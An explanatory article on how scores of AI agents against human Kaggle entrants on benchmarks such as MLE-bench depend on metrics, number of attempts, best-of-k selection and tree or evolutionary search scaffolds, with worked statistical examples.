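# Best-of-k sampling and tree search in comparisons of AI agents with human machine learning engineers

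## What an agent-versus-human score in machine learning engineering measures

Machine learning engineering is the work of turning a dataset and a goal into a program that makes good predictions. An engineer inspects the data, picks a model, trains it, works out why it performs badly and tries again. AI agents, meaning language models that write and run code without a person steering each step, now do this work from start to finish. Evaluators score them against people who have done the same tasks. Part of the interest in these comparisons comes from AI safety. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such agents a step toward AI systems that improve themselves. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proposes its benchmark as a measure of model autonomy for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

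The human scores mostly come from Kaggle, a website where organisations post a dataset and a problem and thousands of people compete to make the best predictions. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). Entrants compete for medals, recognition and sometimes prize money. Each competition leaves a ranked leaderboard, so an evaluator can give an agent the same problem years later and see where its score would have ranked.

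Public reports usually give the result as one number, such as a medal on 70% of tasks. That number depends on the language model, but also on how many attempts the agent had and how the scored attempt was chosen.

### One task, from data to grade

Jin and colleagues print a shortened version of an agent's solution to the Kaggle competition *Jigsaw – Agile Community Rules Classification*. The data includes a table of 2,029 Reddit comments. Each row contains a comment, a rule it may have broken, the forum it came from, two example comments that break the rule, two that do not, and a label for whether the comment broke the rule. A second table has the same columns except the label, and the agent must give the probability that each comment in it broke the rule.

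The metric is AUC, calculated separately for each rule and then averaged. AUC is the chance that a randomly picked comment that breaks the rule gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly picked one that follows it, so guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1.

The agent's script first runs every comment through a ready-made embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. It measures how close the comment is to the rule and to each of the four examples, counts the links in the comment, and fits a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on those features. The second table contains rules that don't appear in the first, so the script tests the classifier on rules it wasn't trained on. It sets aside all the comments under one rule, trains on the rest, and computes the AUC on the comments it set aside. It repeats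 this for every rule and prints the average. Then it trains once more on all 2,029 rows and writes its probabilities to submission.csv, which the grader compares with the hidden answers.

That script uses three kinds of data. The model learns from the training data. The validation data also comes with answers, but the script holds it back from training and uses it to estimate how good the model is. This estimate is the *validation score*. The test data is the second table, and only the grader has its answers, which it uses to compute the *test score*. An agent can compute validation scores as often as it wants and act on them, but it never sees a test score.

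Jin and colleagues point out that ordinary software has tests that pass or fail, whereas the quality of a machine learning solution is a number measured on unseen data. The agent can only estimate that number by running slow training code, and the estimate can be bad. If the script had held back random rows instead of whole rules, it would probably have printed a higher AUC that was less informative about performance on new rules.

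### One attempt already contains many tries

The *backbone model* is the language model that writes the code. It cannot run anything itself, so a surrounding program, the *scaffold* (called a harness in some papers), prompts the model, runs its code, returns the output to it and determines the next prompt. An *attempt*, or run, is one start-to-finish try at a task that ends in one submission. A *candidate solution* is any complete program produced during an attempt that the scaffold could run and score.

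Most later work builds on AIDE, a scaffold from the company Weco AI (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *AIDE*). AIDE prompts the model for a few first drafts, each a single Python file. It sends broken programs back for repair and otherwise requests one change at a time, usually to the best working program so far. At the end it returns the candidate with the best validation score.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) logged AIDE on 17 Kaggle tasks with eight hours per attempt. An average attempt ran about 145 candidate programs, of which 84% crashed, 3% hit the time limit and 13% finished cleanly, leaving roughly 19 working runs. The 3% that timed out took half of the execution time. These proportions surely vary with the backbone model, and the number of candidates varies with the task. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1 to 20 candidates a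 day when training is heavy and the agent has to wait for each experiment to end.

*ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents an agent from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes one 24-hour attempt at telling icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. The metric is log loss, where lower is better and answering "50%" to everything gives about 0.693. An early neural network reached a validation loss of 0.1100. Adding more networks lowered it to 0.1025 and then stopped helping, so the agent restored an earlier saved state and trained decision trees on features that the networks had extracted. When that branch also stopped improving, the agent went back again, combined older pieces, and reached 0.0597. Gold on the original leaderboard of 3,330 teams required a log loss of 0.11374, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, since the agent's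 is its own validation estimate and the gold threshold comes from hidden test data. But the agent won a medal on this task in all three of its attempts, each of which was counted in the statistics as a single try.

### How MLE-bench turns Kaggle into a benchmark

Most of these comparisons use MLE-bench. OpenAI started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, removed those organised by community members, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. OpenAI also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution to each one, excluding the time spent training models. By this estimate, 22 tasks are low complexity (under two hours), 38 are medium (two to ten hours) and 15 are high (more than ten hours). Many papers report results only on the 22 low-complexity tasks, called MLE-bench Lite, because the full set requires so much compute. One 24-hour attempt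 at each of the 75 tasks takes 1,800 GPU-hours.

Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret even after a competition closes. In those cases, Chan and colleagues set aside part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set. They checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the new set as on the original. The agent and the humans are therefore usually scored on different test data, and the agent has somewhat less training data than the humans had. Chan and colleagues expect the scores to be comparable, "especially on average".

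In the standard set-up, an agent gets 24 hours per attempt on a machine with one mid-range GPU. It must train a model to make the predictions, and it may not label the test rows itself or look up other people's solutions. It can send its prediction file as often as it likes to a validation server, which reports whether the format is right but gives no score.

An MLE-bench agent gets less feedback than a human entrant in a Kaggle competition. It receives no outside score before it submits, so it must rely on its own validation. Kaggle competitions often allow up to five submissions a day to a *public* leaderboard, which shows a score on part of the test data while the competition is running. The *private* leaderboard, computed on the rest, decides the final ranking. Chan and colleagues saw that entrants sometimes tuned their work to the public scores, so they grade agents against the private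 leaderboard.

Medals depend on rank, and the cut-offs depend on how many teams entered:

| Medal | Up to 99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |
| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

MLE-bench applies these rules to all 75 competitions, including some for which Kaggle itself gave no medals. A medal can therefore mean different things. Finishing 20th of 50 teams is enough for bronze in a contest to detect insults in online comments, while bronze in the iceberg contest meant beating about 3,000 teams.

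### Medal rate and percentile rank

Raw scores cannot be meaningfully averaged across tasks. For a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* lists a log loss of 1.096 for doing nothing, 0.984 for a gold medal and 0 for a perfect score. Gold was therefore about a tenth of the way from doing nothing to a perfect score. In one of Kaggle's practice competitions on tabular data, gold required an AUC of 0.998, where a perfect score is 1. Evaluators therefore convert scores into leaderboard positions, in one of two ways.

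MLE-bench's headline metric is *medal rate*, the share of attempts whose submission would have earned at least a bronze medal. The best rate in the original paper was 16.9%, from OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE. Jin and colleagues write that the best systems were above 60% by early 2026. The benchmark's public leaderboard has since paused new entries over concerns about fair comparison. *ScienceFlow* reports a medal rate of 70.2%. An attempt that ends without a valid file counts as a failure. Such failures were common in 2024, when even o1-preview produced a valid submission in only 83% of attempts.

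*Percentile rank* is the share of human entries that a submission beats. Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculate it as

P = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100,

where N is the number of entries and R is the submission's rank, with 1 the best. They prefer it to medal rate because it moves with every place gained, whereas a medal turns on one threshold and small accidents near that threshold add noise.

In a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs, a submission can have a high percentile rank and still win no medal. Of the 1,221 teams, 150 tied with a perfect AUC of 1.0. Bronze goes to the top 10%, about 122 teams, so a medal requires a perfect score. Ko and colleagues give the example of a submission with an AUC of 0.99996. It ranks 151st, just behind the tied teams, so its percentile rank is (1221 − 151) / 1220 × 100, or 87.7.

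The choice of metric can reverse a comparison. Ko and colleagues tested plain AIDE against a variant that merges several candidates into one new program. Plain AIDE won gold in 11.8% of attempts and the variant in 5.9%, yet the variant's mean percentile rank was 10.4 points higher. Golds were scarce, and more than half of them across all the versions tested came from the 50-team insult-detection contest. Where human scores are close together, small differences in score produce large differences in percentile rank. In a contest to convert written English into its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th.

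Both metrics depend on which competitions are in the set. On 16 tabular tasks that Weco AI picked, AIDE beat 51% of human entrants on average. Chan and colleagues found that the best models of that time would have beaten the median entrant on only about 10% of MLE-bench tasks, and concluded that their selection was harder.

### Four headlines from one set of attempts

Agents' results vary a lot from one attempt to the next, so evaluators run each task several times, usually three, and combine the results into one figure. The three attempts in *ScienceFlow* won medals on 54, 53 and 51 of the 75 tasks, which average to the 70.2% above. An appendix also reports that at least one attempt won a medal on 54 tasks, or 72.0%. The two figures are close because the second and third attempts won no medals on tasks where the first had failed to win one. The gap is much wider for o1-preview with AIDE,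 for which Chan and colleagues report 16.9% for a single attempt and 34.1% when a medal on any of eight attempts counts.

In this invented example, an agent makes four attempts at each of three competitions, A, B and C. Each competition had 1,001 human teams, so a bronze medal begins at about the 90th percentile. Each cell gives a submission's validation AUC, followed by its percentile rank on the hidden test data.

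| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 → 72 | 0.93 → 84 | 0.92 → 94 | 0.90 → 58 |
| B | 0.78 → 40 | 0.81 → 59 | 0.86 → 45 | 0.80 → 56 |
| C | 0.88 → 91 | 0.89 → 93 | 0.85 → 70 | 0.84 → 66 |

An evaluator could report any of the following about these twelve attempts.

| Headline | Percentile rank | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attempt | 69 | 25% |
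| Best of four by validation score | 74 | 33% |
| Best of four by test score | 82 | 67% |
| Any of the four earns a medal | – | 67% |

The mean attempt is the expected result of a single try. The second and third rows are both *best-of-k* results with k = 4, and a reader who sees only "best of four" cannot tell them apart. Picking by validation score is *self-selection*, which a real entrant can do. Picking by test score is *oracle selection*, which requires the hidden answers and so gives an upper bound. The eight-point difference between them is the *selection gap*. Most of it comes from B, where picking by validation score gives a submission at the 45th percentile, worse than the average of 50 for a random pick. The rest comes from A, where the attempt with the best validation score misses a medal that another attempt won.

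The fourth row is an observed version of *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts meets a fixed threshold. Its medal rate always equals the oracle's, because the best attempt by test score wins a medal exactly when any attempt does. If the evaluator ran four more attempts at each competition, the first row would stay about the same, while the last two could rise but not fall.

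## Calculating what extra attempts add

An evaluator who has run an agent n times on a task can calculate what any smaller number of attempts, k, would have given, without running new experiments. Each subset of k attempts from the batch is one example of what k attempts can produce, so the evaluator averages over all such subsets. One formula does this for pass-or-fail results such as medals, and another for numeric scores such as percentile ranks.

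### Pass@k from a batch of attempts

Suppose that c of the n attempts at a task won a medal. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, which is also the number of subsets of size k in the batch. A subset contains no medal only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) subsets like that. The share of subsets with at least one medal is therefore

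pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who tested OpenAI's Codex model on short Python problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They drew 200 samples for each problem and used the formula for every k up to 100. Making exactly k attempts and checking whether any passed is also right on average, but the result varies a lot from one batch to the next.

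The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed success rate, underestimates pass@k on average because it treats attempts as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can count twice. In the invented example above, competition A had one medal in four attempts. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain that medal, so pass@2 is 50%, but the simpler formula gives 44%.

The evaluator applies the formula to each task separately and then averages the results. In the example, pass@2 is 50% for A, 0% for B and 83% for C, or 44% overall. Pooling all twelve attempts, three of which won medals, gives a similar 45% at k = 2. But at k = 4 the pooled formula gives 75%, although the agent won a medal on only two of the three competitions, because pooling lets medals on C offset failures on B. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes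 a benchmark's pass@k as the average of curves for each problem, each with its own success rate.

Pass@k on hidden grades assumes oracle selection, and the results of Chen and colleagues show how much that can raise a score. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without running the tests, it was correct for 44.5% of problems. An agent that selects its own submission by validation score will usually get a real result on MLE-bench somewhere between its single-attempt rate and pass@k.

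### The expected best of k scores

For numeric scores, sort the n attempts from lowest to highest and call the score in position j x(j). That attempt is the best of a subset whenever the other k − 1 members all come from the j − 1 attempts below it, which happens in C(j − 1, k − 1) subsets. So

expected best of k = the sum over j of x(j) × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k).

Competition A's percentile ranks, from lowest to highest, are 58, 72, 84 and 94. For k = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the expected best of two attempts is 87. Averaged over competitions A, B and C, the expected best is 69 for one attempt, 77 for two and 82 for four. If each attempt is scored 1 for a medal and 0 for no medal, the formula reduces to pass@k.

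Averaging per task matters even more here, because the best percentile rank in a pooled list would usually come from the easiest competition.

The evaluator can estimate self-selection instead of oracle selection by sorting the attempts by validation score and applying the same weights to their test scores. In the example, this gives expected test scores of 69, 75 and 74 for one, two and four attempts.

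The idea of reporting an expected maximum comes from research on tuning neural networks. People often try many settings and report only the best result, so *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. Its estimator, like the shortcut for pass@k, in effect draws with replacement. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimates too low on average and derived the unbiased version above. For A and k = 2, the older estimator gives 84.5 instead of 87.

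### What MLE-bench found in 2024

Chan and colleagues used the pass@k formula to see how many more medals AIDE would win with more attempts. They ran AIDE 16 times on each of the 75 competitions with o1-preview and 36 times with GPT-4o, a weaker OpenAI model. They calculated pass@k only for values of k up to half the number of runs.

| Backbone model | Runs per competition | Medal rate, one attempt | Medal on any of several attempts |
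|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16 | 16.9% | 34.1% (eight attempts) |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 8.7% | 17.0% (six attempts) |

Six attempts with GPT-4o were about as good as one with o1-preview, provided that an oracle picked among the six.

Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o more time per attempt, extending the limit from 24 hours to 100. They let AIDE produce ten times as many candidates and graded its current best candidate every hour. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Many of the medals came in the first couple of hours, and the rest accumulated slowly. The count sometimes fell because AIDE had switched to a worse candidate that looked better.

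Four separate 24-hour attempts did better than one 100-hour attempt, which takes about as long. Each extra attempt adds no more to pass@k than the one before, so four attempts must have given at least 13.7%, the value on a straight line between 8.7% at one attempt and 17.0% at six. Some of the difference may come from how the final answer was chosen, because the oracle chose among the separate attempts, while AIDE had to choose for itself at the end of the long one. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that starting afresh is the better use of time.

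These figures are now out of date. On the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 reached 35.1% in September 2025 with single 12-hour attempts, slightly above o1-preview's best of eight. By February 2026, MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro had reached 61.3%, also in 12 hours.

Newer agents also seem to make better use of long attempts. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran their agents for up to five days and found that they kept improving after the first 24 hours. In *ScienceFlow*, 19 of the 54 tasks that ended with a medal took more than four hours to reach one.

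### Why eight attempts gave 34% and not 77%

If o1-preview had the same 16.9% chance of a medal on every competition, eight attempts would produce at least one medal on 77% of competitions (1 − 0.831^8). The measured figure was less than half that.

The reason is that competitions differ. Suppose the agent has a 55% chance on 30% of the tasks and a 0.5% chance on the rest. Its average is still 17%, but the extra attempts now do much less:

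| Attempts | Every task at 16.9% | 30% of tasks at 55%, the rest at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 30% |
| 8 | 77% | 33% |
| 16 | 95% | 35% |

In the mixed case, the agent wins a medal on nearly all of the easier tasks within four attempts. After that, almost all the tasks still without a medal are ones where it has little chance. The mixed case gives 33% for eight attempts, close to the 34.1% that Chan and colleagues measured. The two groups are invented, and other mixtures would fit as well, but any mixture that fits must contain many tasks on which the agent almost never wins a medal.

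The benchmark's complexity labels account for only a little of this. O1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity tasks, 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. If every task within a level had the same chance, eight attempts per task would still win medals on about 66% of tasks. So most of the difference must be between tasks with the same label. Some of it is related to the type of problem. O1-preview won medals in 60% of attempts at image regression, where the program predicts a number from a picture, and none in eight categories, including object detection and image segmentation.

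Other benchmarks have the same pattern. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real software projects. One agent, using the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have reached 88% in five attempts. A stronger agent, using Devstral 2, rose from 63.5% to 76.2%.

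An agent whose results rarely vary gains almost nothing from extra attempts. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent that operates a computer through its screen made five attempts at each of 50 tasks. It got full credit on all five attempts for 42 tasks, on four attempts for two tasks, and on none for the other six. Its success rate was 87.2% with a single attempt and 88.0% with the best of five.

At large k, the gain from extra attempts depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) models each task's success chance p as a draw from a distribution. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α − 1), the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α). A small α means many tasks are nearly impossible. With α = 0.5, halving the number of unsolved tasks takes four times as many attempts, and with α = 0.3 it takes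 about ten times as many. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a similar result, that this kind of slow improvement appears if and only if the distribution has that shape near zero. Tasks with p = 0 stay unsolved however many attempts are made, so they limit the share of tasks that can be solved.

Two agents with the same average single-attempt medal rate can have very different pass@8 scores, so an evaluator can't calculate pass@8 from that average alone and needs the results for each task.

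### How fast a numeric score rises

When scores are numeric, the gain from extra attempts depends on how much an agent's scores vary on the same task. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of k attempts is on average a certain number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, and that number depends only on k. The table gives the number and applies it to two invented agents, a steady one with a mean score of 70 and a standard deviation of 3, and an erratic one with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10.

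| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.7 | 67.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 75.3 | 79.7 |

The gain grows slowly. Doubling the attempts from eight to 16 adds about a third of a standard deviation, and a total gain of 2.5 standard deviations takes about 100 attempts.

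The erratic agent scores eight points lower on average, but its expected best score is higher when each agent gets eight or more attempts. It would therefore rank first in a best-of-eight comparison and last in a comparison of single attempts. Both rankings are correct for the number of attempts they use. Someone who can run an agent many times and reliably check the results may well prefer the erratic one.

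Developers can also trade single-attempt performance for performance over many attempts, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100 samples. Higher temperatures gave more varied programs, and only one of the 100 has to work to count as a success under pass@100. The settings that give an agent its best average result are therefore probably not the ones that give its best result at k = 100.

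The standard deviation in this calculation has to be the spread between attempts at one task. As with the 77% medal estimate, using the spread of all scores on the benchmark makes the predicted gain much too large, because it includes the differences between easy and hard tasks.

### Attempts that are not independent

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the pass@k formula: the attempts are independent, and n is reasonably large relative to k.

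Bjarnason and colleagues found that separate runs of an agent typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word, small rounding differences in the hardware and software were enough to make runs diverge. In one case, two runs had the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by slightly different phrases. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

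Attempts can be statistically independent and still be very similar. If an agent uses the same pretrained network every time, its scores have a small spread, so extra attempts add little.

Attempts are dependent when they share something that varies from batch to batch, such as a starting draft or a server outage. If the scores are normal and every pair of attempts has correlation ρ, the expected gain from k attempts is √(1 − ρ) times the gain from k independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, eight attempts add 1.01 standard deviations, about as much as four independent attempts.

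The formulas above require the n attempts to be interchangeable, so they don't work if later attempts can read notes from earlier ones. An eighth attempt that has read seven sets of notes is not comparable to a first attempt. To estimate what eight such attempts achieve, the evaluator has to run the whole series of eight several times.

### Rare high scores and common failures

Agents' scores are often far from normally distributed. Suppose an agent scores 50 on 19 attempts out of 20 and 90 on the other one. Its mean is 52 and its standard deviation is 8.7. For 16 attempts, the normal table gives an expected best score of 67, but the true figure is 72. For 32 attempts, the table gives 70 and the true figure is 82. When high scores come from a few lucky attempts, extra attempts keep raising the expected best score for much longer than they would under a normal distribution.

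They are also much harder to measure. An evaluator who runs this agent ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing a 90, and will conclude that extra attempts add nothing. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, reports similarly rare successes. Its agent had occasional strong runs but beat the best existing baseline on the main sub-task in only one of 15 runs. An agent whose true chance was one in 15 would show no successes in 36% of 15-run experiments.

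Crashes and invalid files have the opposite effect. If an agent scores 80 when it submits a valid file and 0 in the 17% of attempts when it doesn't, its mean is 66. Two attempts raise the expected best score to 78, and four raise it to almost 80, the most it can reach. The improvement comes from avoiding failed attempts, since the agent's models still score 80.

### How many attempts a stable estimate needs

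When k equals n, there is only one subset, so the estimate is the best score in the batch, which a single lucky attempt can determine. So it makes sense to stop k at half the number of runs, as Chan and colleagues did.

The unbiased formula for the expected best is especially prone to this problem. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared it with the older estimator in simulations with 30 scores per batch. The older one was too low on average but varied less, and its typical error was smaller. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 tuning trials each, with k equal to n, the unbiased formula picked the worse classifier more often than the older estimator did. They therefore recommend the older, biased estimator. With 100 trials the estimators nearly agreed, so the choice matters much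 less to an evaluator who can do many more runs than k.

Error bars are often calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores and recalculates the result. The bootstrap can't produce a score higher than the best one observed, which is a serious defect when estimating a maximum. Tang and colleagues found that with 50 scores per batch, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by k = 20.

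Even single-attempt medal rates are noisy. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a machine with two GPUs, its medal rate was 10.2% instead of 8.7%, but they checked several logs and found no sign that it had used the second GPU. The 10.2% came from three runs and had a standard error of 2.0 points, so chance could explain the 1.5-point difference. That difference is about half the 3.1 points that GPT-4o gained from running for 100 hours.

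Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to detect a difference between two agents with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. On SWE-bench Verified, where the success rate typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, each agent needs nine runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. MLE-bench has 75 tasks instead of 500, so its results vary more. The standard error for o1-preview, 1.1 points over 16 runs, implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. By the same calculation, detecting a five-point difference takes 13 runs per agent, and detecting a two-point difference takes 76, or about 137,000 GPU-hours per agent. Newer agents may vary less. The three *ScienceFlow* runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, which would reduce the 76 runs to about 17, although three runs are too few to measure a standard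 deviation well.

MLE-bench results usually come from three runs, the minimum that Chan and colleagues recommend, which is too few to calculate pass@k for any k above three. Toledo and colleagues ran most of their agents 20 times per task and showed that using only a few of those runs could easily change the agents' ranking. They advise at least ten runs per task and preferably 20. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs for each pairing in its comparison, on a single coding task with a numeric score.

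Toledo and colleagues recommend that evaluators who can't run all 75 competitions ten times run the 22 low-complexity tasks ten times rather than the full set three times, which takes about as many runs. This is good advice for measuring pass@k or finding out which tasks an agent can do reliably. It's less good for supporting a claim about machine learning engineering in general, because tasks differ so much that results on the 22 easy ones are weak evidence about the rest, however precisely the evaluator measures each one.

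## Building a search over candidate solutions

If an agent makes eight separate attempts, nothing it discovers in the first seven helps with the eighth. Within one attempt, however, the scaffold can store every candidate solution with its validation score and build on the good ones. This requires a *search policy*, which picks the stored candidate to work on next, and a set of *operators*, which turn existing candidates into a new one. Toledo and colleagues split AIDE and its successors into these two parts so that they could change one without changing the other.

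### AIDE's algorithm

AIDE treats a task as a search for the program s with the highest validation score h(s). Jiang and colleagues call h "stateless", meaning that a program's score depends only on the program, not on the steps that led to it. AIDE can therefore return to an old program at any time and compare it with a new one. In practice the comparison is only approximate, because each program computes its own validation score and may split the data differently.

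The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start a tree whose root is an empty program, and make the root the current base.
2. Give the language model the base program and a summary of the tree so far, and ask for a new program.
3. Run the new program and record its validation score.
4. Store the program in the tree as a child of the base.
5. Use the search policy to pick the next base.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the program with the best validation score.

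The search policy in step 5 is a fixed rule that doesn't involve the language model. If the tree has fewer first drafts than the developer asked for, AIDE writes another one from scratch. Otherwise, if a program has crashed and hasn't reached its repair limit, AIDE debugs it. Otherwise, AIDE improves the best working program, which makes the policy *greedy*. The numbers of drafts and repairs are configurable. In *AgentSSL* (2026), which tests whether such agents make use of unlabelled data, the greedy agent gets five drafts and up to five repairs in a row.

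Each of the three operators has its own prompt. The model drafts by outlining a brief plan and then writing the program. It debugs by reading the error log and fixing the fault without changing the approach. It improves a program by making exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser, so that the difference between the child's score and the parent's measures the effect of that change. AIDE will therefore struggle to reach a solution that needs two changes together if the first one lowers the score.

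AIDE's summary contains only the scores, the settings tried and hints for debugging. Every prompt also includes a short preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names. The prompt therefore stays short even after a hundred candidates, whereas many other agents append everything that happens to one growing prompt, which eventually fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The summary may contribute little to AIDE's results, though, because the medal rate was almost the same when Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE without it.

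### A small tree

In this invented attempt, AIDE makes three drafts and may repair a crashed program up to twice. The score is validation AUC.

| Step | Action | Parent | What the program does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | root | Logistic regression on word counts | 0.81 |
| 2 | Draft | root | Neural network | crash |
| 3 | Draft | root | Ensemble of decision trees | 0.84 |
| 4 | Debug | 2 | Neural network, repaired | 0.79 |
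| 5 | Improve | 3 | Adds the length of the text as a feature | 0.86 |
| 6 | Improve | 5 | Grows deeper trees | 0.85 |
| 7 | Improve | 5 | Averages five training runs | crash |
| 8 | Debug | 7 | Averages five training runs, repaired | 0.87 |

AIDE finishes its three drafts before it tries to fix the crash at step 2. Step 6 lowers the score, so at step 7 AIDE goes back to program 5 and tries a different change. If the budget runs out after step 8, AIDE returns program 8.

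AIDE never extends the logistic regression from step 1 or the repaired neural network from step 4. Neural networks often start badly and improve a lot with tuning, but AIDE would extend this one only if it became the best program in the tree, which can't happen without tuning.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, spends part of the budget on candidates that it has explored less. In the version that Toledo and colleagues built, each candidate v has a visit count N(v), which is the number of evaluations so far of v and everything descended from it, and Q(v), the mean score of those evaluations. The search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

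UCT(v) = Q(v) + c × √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

where u is the parent of v. UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds for trees". The first term favours branches that have scored well. The second is large for a child with few visits whose parent has many, and the constant c determines how much this counts.

When the search reaches a candidate with no children, it applies an operator several times to create several children, five by default. It repairs any that crash, scores them, and updates N and Q for every candidate on the path back to the root. The validation score replaces the simulated games that a Go program can play to the end to judge a position. Toledo and colleagues also rescale all scores so that the worst seen so far is 0 and the best is 1, which lets them use c = 0.25 for every task.

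Suppose that an attempt has produced three drafts, A, B and C, and two improved versions of A, called A1 and A2.

| Candidate | Validation AUC | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| A1 (child of A) | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| A2 (child of A) | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.2 |

AIDE would extend A1, the best program. For the tree search, the root has five visits and A has three, with a mean of (0.6 + 1.0 + 0.0) / 3 = 0.53. The values for the root's children are

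- A: 0.53 + 0.25 × √(1.61 / 3) = 0.72
- B: 0.50 + 0.25 × √(1.61 / 1) = 0.82
- C: 0.20 + 0.25 × √(1.61 / 1) = 0.52

so the search extends B. If B's first child then has a rescaled score of 0.8, B's visit count rises to 2 and its mean to 0.65. With c = 0 the search would have gone to A, whose mean is slightly higher than B's, and from there to A1, the same choice as AIDE's.

A's mean is low because A2 turned out badly. This is an odd reason to leave the branch, since the agent submits only its best program and can discard A2. Averages make more sense in a game, where a player who enters a risky position has to accept whatever outcome follows.

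Other agents replace the validation score with a reward. *ML-Master* (Liu, Cai et al., 2025) gives a candidate −1 if it fails. Otherwise the candidate gets one point for beating the best score so far by any margin, one for fixing a bug and one for completing a round of improvement. The agent also stops extending a candidate after more than three failed attempts to improve it by at least 0.1%, so that a branch with a good record can't use up the whole budget.

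### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and picks parents from it at random, favoring better ones. It then creates a new candidate by improving one parent or combining two (*crossover*). In the version by Toledo and colleagues, the population has a fixed size, new candidates replace the worst ones, and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to its rescaled score.

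Hambardzumyan and colleagues use ranks instead of scores in AIRA2. If the population has N candidates and candidate i has rank r(i), with 1 the best, the chance of picking it is

p(i) = (N − r(i) + 1)^(1/T) / the sum of the same expression over all candidates.

A low temperature T makes the search greedier, and a high one spreads the choices out. AIRA2 uses T = 0.2, so the exponent is 5. The best of the five candidates above gets a weight of 5^5 = 3,125, followed by 1,024, 243, 32 and 1. Dividing each weight by the total of 4,425 gives the last column below.

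| Candidate | Greedy | Monte Carlo tree search | Evolution, by score | Evolution, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | next | – | 43% | 71% |
| A | – | – | 26% | 23% |
| B | – | next | 22% | 5% |
| C | – | – | 9% | 0.7% |
| A2 | – | – | 0% | 0.02% |

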